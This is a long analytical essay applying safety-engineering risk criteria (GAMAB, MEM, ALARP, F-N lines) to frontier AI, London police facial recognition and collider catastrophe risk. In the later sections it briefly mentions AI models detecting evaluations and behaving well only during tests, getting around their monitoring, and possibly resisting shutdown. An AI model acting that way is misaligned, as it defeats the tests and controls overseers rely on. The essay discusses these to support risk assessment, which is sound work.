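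The other route is explicit estimation. An engineer estimates how often a hazard could lead to harm and how severe the harm would be, in numbers or words, and compares the result with criteria based on EU or national rules. In the clinic example, suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse the new model and its safeguards stop all but 3% of them. If a fifth of the remaining 30 succeed, there are six clinic break-ins a year. But the number of people who try could as easily be 100 or 10,000, so the estimate ranges from 0.6 to 60 break-ins a year.

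That range is wide, but it might be good enough. The model would pass a limit of 100 break-ins a year even on the worst estimate, and would fail a limit of 0.1 even on the best. The larger problem is that no law sets any limit. The rail regulation has had numerical targets for some technical failures since 2015. Engineers need not reduce the risk further if a failure that could directly kill many people occurs at most once in a billion operating hours, or once in ten million hours if it would typically affect very few people and kill at least one. These targets depend on deaths, so they don't cover a stolen medical file. They also concern equipment that fails, whereas a model that helps a thief may be working as its user intended.

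AI developers have not filled this gap. All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and Stelling and colleagues found that companies defined many thresholds with words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

Since the rail regulation allows estimates in words, the nearest equivalent in AI is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. A developer might argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm anyway, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. Anthropic's earlier policies listed the controls required at each level of capability, much as a code of practice does. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models and now asks what argument a developer should be able to make. It acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment,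 and concludes that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. Railways already have an independent assessor in that role, and rules from which to derive the limit on acceptable risk.

A developer can also create the missing record by starting small. The company in the example could release its model to 1,000 security professionals for a year, count the misuse and then admit more users, so that each stage becomes the reference for the next. But even if none of the 1,000 misused the model, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 cases among 10 million users. The public is also probably less trustworthy than a group the company has vetted. Somebody would still have to decide how much misuse to allow in the first stage, without a record to compare it with.

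## Police facial recognition judged by each rule

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) first tested live facial recognition in 2016 and has used it in ordinary policing since 2020, so the system has a record that many AI systems lack. Cameras on a van or lamppost scan the faces of passers-by, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If the similarity score reaches a set threshold, nearby officers get an alert and decide whether to stop the person. The system immediately deletes everyone else's biometric data. Its main harms are wrongful stops and lost privacy, so it is a fair test of whether rules that engineers designed around deaths also work for other harms.

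### Ten false alerts in three million faces

Between September 2024 and September 2025, the cameras scanned more than three million faces and led to 962 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Ten alerts were false, meaning the software had matched a passer-by with a picture of somebody else. Officers did not stop four of those ten people, spoke to the other six for under five minutes each, and arrested nobody because of a false alert.

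Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* reports that most of the people the software flagged were not wanted for arrest. That would put the total number of alerts at around 2,000. Some of the people not wanted for arrest were on the watchlist because of court orders, which officers stop them to check. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* gives similar figures for calendar year 2025, with 3.5 million faces and 1,010 arrests.

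All these counts come from the police, and a wrongful stop can be much more serious than a short conversation. Shaun Thompson, a Black community volunteer, has called the technology "stop and search on steroids". In February 2024, the software matched him with a picture of his brother. Officers near London Bridge questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints.

Eight of the ten people in the false alerts were Black. The Met says in the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* that the sample is very small and the imbalance is not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. About 13.5% of Londoners are Black. If the same were true of the people scanned, and every face were equally likely to cause a false alert, eight or more out of ten would be Black about four times in a million.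 The share was probably higher, because the Met often puts its cameras in places with larger Black populations, such as Croydon and Lewisham. But if 40% of the people scanned were Black, the probability would still be only about 1%. It reaches the usual cut-off of 5% only when about half of them are Black.

The cause may be the watchlist rather than the software. If a watchlist contains many Black people, Black passers-by have more potential lookalikes on it. That would matter to an engineer trying to fix the problem, but not much to the person officers stop.

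### What the independent test could detect

The main independent evidence on accuracy is the National Physical Laboratory's *Equitability study* (2023). Around 400 volunteers each walked past cameras about ten times, among crowds of more than 130,000 people in London and Cardiff. With the match threshold at 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, the software falsely matched one person in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000 images, as Computer Weekly reported, and one in 60,000 against a list of 1,000. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at that setting. False matches were more common at 0.58 and 0.56. Mansfield, who wrote the report, told MPs that low thresholds produced a bias against Black people, according to The Register.

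The Met never sets its match threshold below 0.6 and typically uses 0.64, and it cites the study as proof that its system is balanced (Metropolitan Police, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*). Pete Fussey, who led an independent review of the Met's early trials, thinks the study cannot support that claim. All seven false matches at 0.6 involved people from ethnic minorities, according to Briefly's *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition*, a digest of press coverage. There were no false matches at 0.64 (Biometric Update, *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*).

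Zero false alerts in a test of this size is weak evidence that groups don't differ at 0.64, because at the rate the Met has since recorded on the street, a crowd of 130,000 would produce less than one. The study found no bias at the Met's usual setting, but it would probably have missed a moderate one.

Differences between groups can be very large in other police systems. The laboratory also tested the software that police use to search their national database for a suspect's picture after a crime. Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reported that this software gave false positives for 5.5% of Black subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 0.04% of white subjects. Those figures do not apply to the Met's live cameras, which people often confuse with the database software.

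### The law so far

No British statute deals specifically with live facial recognition. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had used it unlawfully, because its rules did not make clear who could go on a watchlist or where officers could put the cameras. The force had also not done enough to check the software for bias. But the court considered the interference with Mr Bridges's privacy proportionate.

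The Met rewrote its policy in September 2024. Officers may now use the cameras only in crime hotspots or places where people often go missing, to protect events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests a particular wanted person will be. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued that this still left officers too much discretion. The High Court ruled against them in April 2026 in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), finding the limits clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal was planned.

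The court did not decide whether 962 arrests justify scanning three million faces, because the claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. The judges also refused to hear expert evidence on how well the cameras work, because it was irrelevant to whether the rules were clear.

Parliament may have to set the rules for police facial recognition. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, published on 4 November 2026, the Home Office promises a law that would let police use the cameras only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. It also promises compulsory independent testing for bias and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules.

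### GAMAB: better than stop and search, until scans count

Stop and search is the obvious older practice to compare with facial recognition, although the two differ in purpose. Officers mostly search people for drugs or weapons, whereas police use the cameras to find particular people. In the year to March 2023, about one search in seven in England and Wales led to an arrest, so officers searched about six other people for each person they arrested.

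With the cameras, officers stop about one person without arresting them for each person they arrest, and most of the people stopped but not arrested were on the watchlist. For every 160 arrests, officers stopped one person because the software had misidentified them. If only stops count as harm, the cameras pass easily. London's search figures may differ from the national ones, but only a large difference would change this result.

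The cameras probably also pass when each group is judged separately. Police searched Black people about four times as often as white people in that year. The cameras' false alerts may be even more unequal, but they are so rare that Black Londoners still face far fewer wrongful stops per arrest from the cameras than from searches.

English courts accept that scanning a face interferes with privacy even if the system deletes the data at once, so this count includes everyone scanned. The cameras scan more than 3,100 people per arrest, while stop and search affects about seven people per arrest. On a simple count of people affected, the cameras fail by a factor of more than 400.

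A simple count treats a camera scan as equal to a police search, which hardly anyone believes. For each arrest, using the cameras means about five fewer people are searched but 3,100 are scanned. The cameras therefore pass under GAMAB only if one search is at least as bad as 620 scans.

The police would say that facial recognition is clearly acceptable because they put up signs, the scan takes an instant, and they keep nothing about almost everyone scanned. They also cite surveys in which 80% to 85% of Londoners support the cameras. The Court of Appeal took a similar view in *Bridges*, reasoning that an effect that is negligible for one person does not become weightier because many other people experience it too.

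Safety engineers do the opposite whenever they add up tiny risks of death across a population. But the critics describe a harm that adding up moments wouldn't measure. Big Brother Watch objects that the technology "treats millions of innocent people like suspects", and Carlo fears that people will stay away from protests if they expect cameras there. On this view, the harm is that nobody can walk through a city centre without the police checking who they are. An exchange rate between scans and searches would leave that harm out, however many scans it counted.

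The Met also continues to search people, so using cameras as well adds scans and stops. Compared with a year of searches alone, the cameras fail unless they lead officers to search fewer people, however little each scan matters. As with frontier AI, the result depends largely on the choice of baseline.

### MEM: no background rate that anyone could defend

Applying MEM requires the yearly rate at which police wrongly stop people without the cameras' help, in the group where that rate is lowest. No published figure seems to measure this. Police keep records of searches, but a search that finds nothing may still have been lawful and reasonable, and an officer who mistakenly stops the wrong person may never record it.

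Search rates are the nearest substitute. Police in England and Wales searched about 6 in every 1,000 white people in the year to March 2023. MEM's limit is a twentieth of that, or 3 in 10,000. The cameras led to six wrongful stops among about nine million Londoners, or fewer than 1 in a million, so they would pass with a risk less than 1/400 of the limit. The risk is higher than this average for people who pass the cameras often, but someone who walks past them 100 times a year still has a risk of about 1 in 5,000, which is under the limit.

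As at the benefits office, though, the limit depends on past practice, so a force that had searched twice as many people would have twice as high a limit for its cameras. If the limit were based on a group that police hardly ever search, such as women over 70, it would be close to zero.

MEM amounts to a ban on scans, as it did on secret filming. It allows a new technology to add at most a twentieth of the existing rate of a harm. Before facial recognition existed, police did not check people's faces against a database in the street, so the permitted number of scans is zero.

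### Where an upper limit could go

For scanning, ALARP's upper limit has to describe what police may not do at all. Good candidates would be keeping the faces of people who match nobody on a watchlist and adding people to a watchlist merely for attending lawful protests. The EU's AI Act sets the limit much lower, banning police from using live facial recognition in public except for a few purposes, such as finding kidnapping victims, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. Each use normally needs prior authorisation from a court or independent authority.

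For wrongful stops, an authority could set a limit based on the rate that good practice achieves, as British officials did with workplace chemicals. In a six-month pilot on Croydon's high street, the cameras scanned 470,000 people and produced one false alert (Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*). A British Transport Police trial also produced one, among more than 500,000 faces. A rate of about 1 in 500,000 is therefore achievable in busy places. To allow for harder sites, a reasonable limit might be one wrongful stop per 100,000 people scanned, for every ethnic group large enough to measure. No authority has adopted such a figure.

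The Met's overall rate, six in three million, is a fifth of this proposed limit. It is less certain that the Met meets the limit for Black passers-by. If all six people officers stopped were Black, it does so only if at least 20% of the people scanned were Black. That seems likely given where the cameras are used, but an assessor should have the actual figure.

A rate would not have protected Thompson, because his stop became serious through how officers behaved after the alert. So the limit should also forbid officers from threatening anyone with arrest based only on a match.

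### Which further measures are reasonably practicable

Below the upper limit, the Met would have to keep looking for ways to reduce both harms. Raising the minimum threshold from 0.6 to 0.64 would be easy to justify, because the Met typically uses 0.64 already and so would lose few arrests. The change would rule out using 0.6, which would produce about 500 false alerts in three million scans, according to the laboratory's figures for a watchlist of 10,000.

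A higher threshold is harder to justify. Suppose a threshold of 0.68 would prevent all six wrongful stops but miss 5% of the arrests (an invented figure). The police would give up 48 arrests, or eight for each wrongful stop prevented. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, they could refuse to raise the threshold if losing an arrest is at least slightly worse than wrongly stopping someone for five minutes.

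Shorter watchlists also reduce false matches, because each face is compared with fewer pictures. A list a tenth as long produces about a tenth as many false matches. The police would lose some arrests, but they could keep the people wanted for the most serious crimes on the list. The London Assembly reports that Zoë Garbett, one of its Green members, wants the law to limit the cameras to such crimes, although her first demand is that the Met stop using them altogether. Over a quarter of the 962 arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls, so a shorter list could still lead to many of the arrests that the police value most.

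Officers already check alerts, but this safeguard is weaker than the Met implies, because they stopped six of the ten people in the false alerts. A second officer could compare the pictures before anyone approaches the person. This would cost little, although some people would walk out of sight in the meantime. Both officers might still have failed to tell Thompson from his brother.

Only fewer or better-chosen deployments can reduce the number of people scanned. In Croydon, the police scanned about 2,700 people per arrest. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the transport police's trial cost £320,000 and led directly to no arrests. With so little benefit to justify the scans, that trial would be hard to defend however accurate the software was. The Met could restrict its cameras to places where they have a good record or where it has specific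 intelligence about a wanted person. The government's promised test, that wanted people "could be present in an area", would exclude very little in a city of nine million.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether such a restriction sacrifices too much. The Met has not published the true cost of its deployments, as Garbett (2026) complains in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*. The benefits are also uncertain. Crime around the Croydon cameras was 10.5% lower than a year earlier, but without a similar area for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused. Police would have caught some of the arrested people without the cameras, though probably not the woman in Croydon who had been at large for more than 20 years.

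### Three rules, two ways of counting

| Rule | If only wrongful stops count | If every scan counts |
|---|---|---|
| GAMAB, compared with stop and search | Passes easily | Passes only if one search is as bad as 620 scans |
| MEM | No defensible background rate | Fails, because the background rate is zero |
| ALARP, with the limits proposed above | Probably tolerable; raise the minimum threshold to 0.64 | Tolerable only where the cameras bring enough benefit; stop using them elsewhere |

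Better data could settle several of these entries. The Met could estimate the ethnicity of passers-by at a sample of deployments, which would show whether the false alerts are biased and whether any group is over the limit. It could publish its costs. It could also randomly choose which of a set of similar hotspots get the cameras, then compare crime and arrests in those with and without them.

The gap between the two columns would remain. Police and campaigners agree on roughly how many faces the cameras scanned and how many alerts were false, but they disagree about whether a scan that leaves no trace harms the person scanned, and whether a harm too small to notice can become large when it happens to three million people. A larger accuracy study wouldn't settle either question, and better data wouldn't give MEM a defensible background rate.

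William Webster, the official who oversees police use of biometrics, supports the planned law but asked on 17 November how it will measure necessity and proportionality, and who will decide whether a use is acceptable (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026)). The government had not yet put the bill before Parliament. The Met is extending its facial recognition cameras to the West End and Soho, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026). Many of the people scanned there will be visitors who had no vote on any of this.

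## Rare catastrophes

The Met's critics had ten false alerts to examine, but some of the AI harms that people fear most have never happened. There is no record of them to study, and a society might not recover from the first case.

Deaths would be a poor measure of many of these harms. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, requires every signatory to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; manipulation of whole populations or powerful decision-makers; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Companies must also consider further examples, including concentration of power and damage to democratic processes.

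A cyberattack could leave a country without reliable electricity for months. A small group could use AI to take over a government without killing anyone, and the people there might never get another chance to vote. A seizure of power may leave nobody able to reverse it, whereas an office can pay back a wrongly refused benefit.

### What an average hides

Suppose a country can choose between two systems for paying benefits. The first wrongly cuts off 100 claimants every year. The second makes no such mistakes, but each year it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of corrupting its records and cutting off all one million claimants for months. Both systems harm 100 people a year on average.

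Over 50 years, the first system cuts off 5,000 people. The second has a 99.5% chance of cutting off nobody and a 0.5% chance of cutting off a million, so its average is also 5,000, but it will never cut off that number. Haugen and Rausand make a similar point about cost-benefit analysis: a company is certain to pay for its safety measures, but the average loss they prevent never occurs, because there is either a very large accident or none. They suggest it may be necessary to consider the maximum loss as well as the expected one.

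People can also recover more easily from scattered harm. When 100 people a year lose their income, relatives and charities can help, and the office can learn from its mistakes. If a million people lose their income in the same week, charities run out of food and landlords go unpaid. Primatech's *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria* (2012), a consultancy paper on industrial plants, gives a smaller example. Losing ten pumps at once may cost more than replacing them, because the loss disrupts the rest of the process.

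An analyst can include such effects in the estimate of damage, and the average for the second system would then be higher than for the first. The average therefore misses part of the difference between the systems because the estimate is incomplete. The rest depends on a value judgement about whether avoiding the worst outcome deserves extra weight, which a more complete estimate cannot settle.

### A line for large accidents

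Societal risk is the risk of a single event harming many people. Engineers often limit it with an F-N line, which gives the highest tolerable yearly frequency F of events that kill N or more people. F falls as N rises.

HSE has one fixed point for such a line. Haugen and Rausand quote its criterion that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this on what people had tolerated from the industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Extending it to larger accidents requires a slope:

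F(N) = (1 / 5,000) × (50 / N)ᵃ

If a is 1, the limit is inversely proportional to the number of deaths. Høj explains in *F-N Criterion lines* that every point on the line then has the same product of frequency and deaths, which here is 0.01 deaths a year. If a is 2, the limit is inversely proportional to the square of the number of deaths.

| Deaths in one event | Yearly limit if a = 1 | Yearly limit if a = 2 |
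|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 8 billion | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² | 8 × 10⁻²¹ |

For a million deaths, the two limits differ by a factor of 20,000. Choosing the steeper limit means treating each death in that event as 20,000 times as important as each death in an accident that kills 50. No experiment can show whether that weighting is right. The calculation also applies a figure for people living near industrial plants far outside its original use.

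HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a policy of not enforcing risk reduction on purely societal grounds at sites with large quantities of dangerous substances. Under this policy, companies should voluntarily take measures of low or reasonable cost, and may make larger improvements when they replace old plant. But HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* cites guidance that judgements of gross disproportion should reflect the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". Societal risk therefore seems to have served more as a reason to spend extra on safety than as a limit that could close a site.

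An authority can draw the same kind of line for people who lose their income instead of people who die, but it has to choose a new starting point. Suppose, for illustration, it decides that cutting off 1,000 or more claimants at once is intolerable if it happens more than once in ten years. With a slope of 1, the limit for a million claimants is once in 10,000 years, and the second benefits system just meets it. With a slope of 2, the limit is once in 10 million years, and the system exceeds it by a factor of 1,000.

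For damage to infrastructure, the horizontal axis could show money lost. Primatech describes setting tolerable frequencies this way. There is no obvious quantity to plot for a seizure of power, so an authority could instead limit how often a defined event may happen. Norway's petroleum regulator has done this for offshore platforms. According to Haugen and Rausand, its criterion is that each type of accident should impair a platform's main safety functions, such as usable escape routes, less than once in 10,000 years, whether or not anyone is hurt.

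### Two tolerable systems that do not add up

*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues against F-N lines mainly because of a mathematical flaw. Two systems that are each just tolerable should also be just tolerable together, but with F-N lines they may not be.

*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example with a criterion line of 1/N, which allows accidents killing N or more people at most 1/N times a year. One system has an accident that kills 10 people every ten years on average, and another has one that kills 100 every hundred years. Both are exactly on the line. If an assessor treats them as one system, their combined allowance is 2/N. Accidents killing 10 or more then have a combined frequency of 0.11 a year, which is 55% of the allowance of 0.2, and accidents killing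 100 or more use 50% of theirs. A company that owned both systems could let each accident become 80% more frequent and still pass, although each system would then fail on its own.

Evans and Verlander also object that a line can lead to unreasonable decisions, because the verdict depends only on the point where a system comes closest to the limit or exceeds it most. Two invented systems illustrate this, again with the line of 1/N. The first passes because it stays 1% below the line for every accident size up to 1,000 deaths, yet it kills about 7.4 people a year on average. The second kills about one person a year on average but fails, because its only kind of accident, which kills 100 people, is 1% more frequent than the line allows.

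Their alternative is to minimise expected disutility. An assessor scores how bad each possible accident would be, multiplies each score by the accident's frequency and adds up the results. If society especially dislikes large accidents, the scores can rise faster than the number of deaths. Because the total for two systems is the sum of their separate totals, combining them cannot change the verdict.

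Supporters of F-N lines can answer the second objection by using the line only as an upper limit. Under the ALARP duty, the risk from any system that passes, including the one that kills 7.4 people a year, would still have to be reduced as far as reasonably practicable. The inconsistency would remain unless an authority set a single allowance shared among all the systems it covers, like the one suggested under MEM.

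A better defence of the lines is that expected disutility works badly when nobody knows the probability of the worst event. Suppose an accident's score is the square of the number of deaths. An accident that kills 100 people every year scores 10,000. A one in ten billion chance of killing all 8 billion people scores 6.4 billion, so the total depends almost entirely on a guess about human extinction. With a line, an assessor can at least judge the smaller accidents separately. This is an advantage for AI, where guesses about extinction are much less reliable than data on everyday failures.

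### A limit for destroying the Earth

Physicists have had to consider a risk limit for an unprecedented event. In 1999, before a particle collider called RHIC started up at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, some people feared that it might create "killer strangelets". These hypothetical particles would fuse with ordinary matter in a runaway reaction until they had consumed the Earth. Theory gave strong reasons to think this impossible. Because similar natural collisions had not destroyed the Moon or noticeable numbers of stars, two groups of physicists could also calculate upper bounds on the risk.

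One group's main result was that the collider had a less than 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing everyone over its planned ten years, a bound the group called safe and stringent. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2000) multiplied this bound by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would have approved the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people. If society is averse to risk, as is usually assumed, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of 120 people. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called Kent's multiplication "absurd".

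Kent did not believe that the collider would kill anyone. The figure was an upper bound, and the true risk could well have been zero. But he argued that anyone who relies on a bound alone should be willing to go ahead even if the true risk is as high as the bound.

He derived an acceptable limit from British policy on radioactive waste, which he read as ruling out a yearly risk above 10⁻⁶ of killing about five people. Destroying the Earth would kill roughly a billion times as many people, so he divided the limit by a billion and got 10⁻¹⁵ a year. He then counted future people. If 10 billion people were alive at any time for the next billion years and each lived for 100 years, the Earth's destruction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. That is 10 million times the number of people alive, which lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year. He thought the risk should be far below the limit in both cases.

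The British F-N line with a slope of 1 gives a limit of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹² for 6 billion deaths, roughly 2,000 times more lenient than Kent's first figure. His starting point was much stricter, partly because the waste policy used 10⁻⁶ as the level at which operators could stop reducing the risk, whereas HSE's criterion marks where risk becomes intolerable. Kent's method needs a policy for small accidents rather than an older collider as a baseline, and regulators' policies vary widely between fields.

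Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an "asteroid test" instead. Under this test, an artificial risk of human extinction is acceptable if it is lower than the risk from asteroids, which is perhaps 10⁻⁹ a year. The test is close to MEM, but its baseline is the natural risk to the human species rather than to a ten-year-old child. Kent objected that an unavoidable natural danger does not justify an avoidable artificial one. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out how many people die of natural causes. He also noted that people may be able to deflect asteroids, which would make that risk avoidable too.

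Others replied that setting limits as strict as Kent's ignores the benefits of research and might stop all progress. Kent partly accepted the first criticism, since physics might one day lead to a discovery that saves many lives. But in that case, the laboratory should argue that the benefits justify the risk, and it had instead claimed that the risk was negligible. In response to the second criticism, he thought that more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments could have tightened the bounds on the risk considerably before the collider ran at full power.

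Kent's most useful advice for AI is that society should agree on limits before anyone proposes a risky experiment. He also wanted people with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate. Otherwise, the limit is whatever the scientists in charge find reassuring. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of destroying the world had been above three in a million. Kent could find no calculation behind that number. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made it up.

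### Why nobody can test for 1 in 100 million

Showing by observation alone, with 95% confidence, that a system meets a catastrophe risk limit of 10⁻⁸ a year would take about 300 million years of operation without a catastrophe. No AI system has killed a million people in the four years since ChatGPT came out. If the yearly risk had been constant, that record would rule out only risks above about 53% at the same confidence level.

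Running many copies of a model at once does not solve this, because the copies share the same flaws and face the same world. A thousand copies collect a thousand years of experience in one year, but their failures are not independent. Counting requests instead of years can also be misleading. If a model handled 300 million test requests without a dangerous failure, its failure rate would probably be below 10⁻⁸ per request, but a service that answers a billion requests a day could still have ten such failures daily.

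The tests may also differ from real use in the ways that matter most. A laboratory cannot test a model by letting it attack a real power grid. The European code lists a model's ability to detect when it is being evaluated among the possible sources of risk, because such a model could behave well only during tests.

Theoretical arguments can support much smaller probabilities than tests can, but Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, identified a limit on these as well. An expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe really gives the probability on the assumption that the argument is watertight. The full probability is

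P = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

As an invented example, suppose a developer argues that the risk of catastrophe is 10⁻⁸. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, and such a mistake would mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 10⁻⁶. That is a hundred times the limit, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake.

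The collider reports show that the chance of an expert mistake may be higher than 1 in 1,000. One group wrote that running RHIC for 500 million years would be safe, although its own bound allowed a high probability of destroying the Earth in that time. The other group's first draft said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but the group withdrew the remark after Kent's criticism.

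*Uncertain Risks* (Johnson, 2022), a law article that uses collider risk as its case study, adds that experimental science cannot avoid this kind of uncertainty, because its purpose is to go beyond what people know. Training a model more capable than any before it has the same difficulty, because the developer does not know everything the model will be able to do and trains it partly to find out.

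### What can stand in for a test

Engineers who work with tiny probabilities usually break an accident into steps they can measure. Under the American aviation rule, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer tests an aircraft for that long, so engineers estimate how often each part fails and combine the figures. Airlines also fly so many hours that a badly wrong estimate should eventually show up in accident records.

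The weak point is the assumption that the parts fail independently. Suppose three safeguards stand between an AI model and a catastrophe, and each fails once in 500 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together about once in 125 million attempts. But if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a single flaw defeats all three, the combined failure rate is at least 1 in 10,000. This could happen if each safeguard used a copy of the same model. (These numbers are invented too.)

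A rule that doesn't depend on estimating a probability may therefore be more useful. Haugen and Rausand list one such rule, that no single failure or error should lead to an accident. For AI, this could mean that no single person, monitoring program or model can remove all the safeguards. An outside inspector could check much of this by examining how the company has arranged its systems.

An authority could also copy Norway's approach and limit failures of the functions that keep a catastrophe from developing, such as the ability to shut a model down. A developer that carried out 30,000 shutdown drills without a failure could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts fail under those conditions. A failed drill would warn the developer of an ordinary fault before any harm had occurred, but the drills would not show what happens if a model tries to prevent the shutdown.

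### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, the levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares these with risk thresholds, which directly limit the probability and severity of harm. Risk thresholds can be set for harms other than death. One example in the paper limits how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

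Risk thresholds make it harder for a company to wait until it has seen its results before deciding what is acceptable. They also let it spend its safety budget consistently across different dangers. But they depend on estimates that are extremely hard to make for AI, and they give companies a reason to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore proposed that companies use a risk threshold to help set a capability threshold, then rely mainly on the capability threshold for decisions. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk thresholds to work out which safety measures are adequate.

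Suppose, with invented numbers, that an authority limits the risk of an AI-assisted attack that blacks out a country for a month to 1 in 10,000 a year. Ten groups a year would try such an attack, and the developer's safeguards would stop all but 1% of them from getting the model's help. The limit then requires

10 × 0.01 × p ≤ 1 / 10,000

where p is the chance that a group with the model's help succeeds. So p may be at most 1 in 1,000, and the developer would set its capability threshold at the skills that would take a group to that level. If the safeguards stopped only 90% of the groups, p could be at most 1 in 10,000, and the threshold would have to be lower.

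Each number in the calculation could be wrong by a factor of ten. The calculation is still worthwhile because it requires the developer to write down why a particular capability is too dangerous. An outsider can then dispute the estimated number of attackers or the strength of the safeguards without guessing the probability of the whole catastrophe.

### What the European code asks for

Under Commitment 4 of the code, signatories must decide whether each systemic risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable. For each of the four named risks, they define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, and may also include the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above what the model has reached. For other systemic risks, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

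The company must then explain how it uses the tiers and why this keeps the risk acceptable. It must include a safety margin in case its tests are wrong, the model later improves, or people or the model get around the safeguards. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then repeat the assessment.

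These duties are stricter than those many companies had set themselves, but the code does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Companies also have to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they may do so in words, such as calling a high-impact event "unlikely". That word could describe a month-long blackout with a yearly probability of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. Under any F-N line, that difference would determine whether the risk is acceptable.

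The tiers can be measurable without being well chosen. A test can show whether a model can break into a certain kind of control system, but not whether society should accept the risk from a model that can almost do so. The company has to give the EU's AI Office a justification for accepting that risk, but without a public limit, the Office has little to compare it with.

Reviews of what developers have written so far suggest that the step is often missing. Stelling and colleagues, who gave the low scores for risk tolerance mentioned earlier, explain that without a stated tolerance, outsiders have to infer it from the safeguards a company chooses and may not notice when standards slip. Even a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would score only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. Most of the 12 developers scored close to zero for committing to look for previously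 unknown risks, which thresholds for known risks such as cyberattacks don't cover.

In 2026, there was still no stable scientific consensus on methods, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, which also judged that new safety practices often conflicted with established risk management. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no agreement on what counts as the "state of the art" risk modelling that the European code requires. The methods used for nuclear plants assume that engineers can list the main ways a system may fail. A general-purpose model can fail in too many ways to list, and some of its failures look like correct answers. There are detailed scenarios for AI catastrophes, but few methods for estimating their probabilities.

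One of the newer methods that Jackson and colleagues describe is to trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, write down the assumptions, and place the risk in a broad band. This might distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000, which would be enough to reject some plans, but it will not distinguish 1 in 10 million from 1 in 100 million.

### The three rules without a record

No existing AI system has caused a catastrophe of this kind, so under GAMAB a new model can only be compared with a clean record. If that record counts as zero risk, every new model fails, because nobody can prove that its risk is zero. A model with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 will probably pass for centuries if it only has to keep a clean record. Developers usually substitute marginal risk, which has the further problem that each company can justify its own model by pointing to the others while the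 total risk grows.

GAMAB may still help with the steps that come before a catastrophe. A developer can compare how often a new model and an existing one try to get around their monitoring, or how often their safeguards fail in tests. If the new model does worse, the developer has a good reason to hold it back, but a better result would not show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

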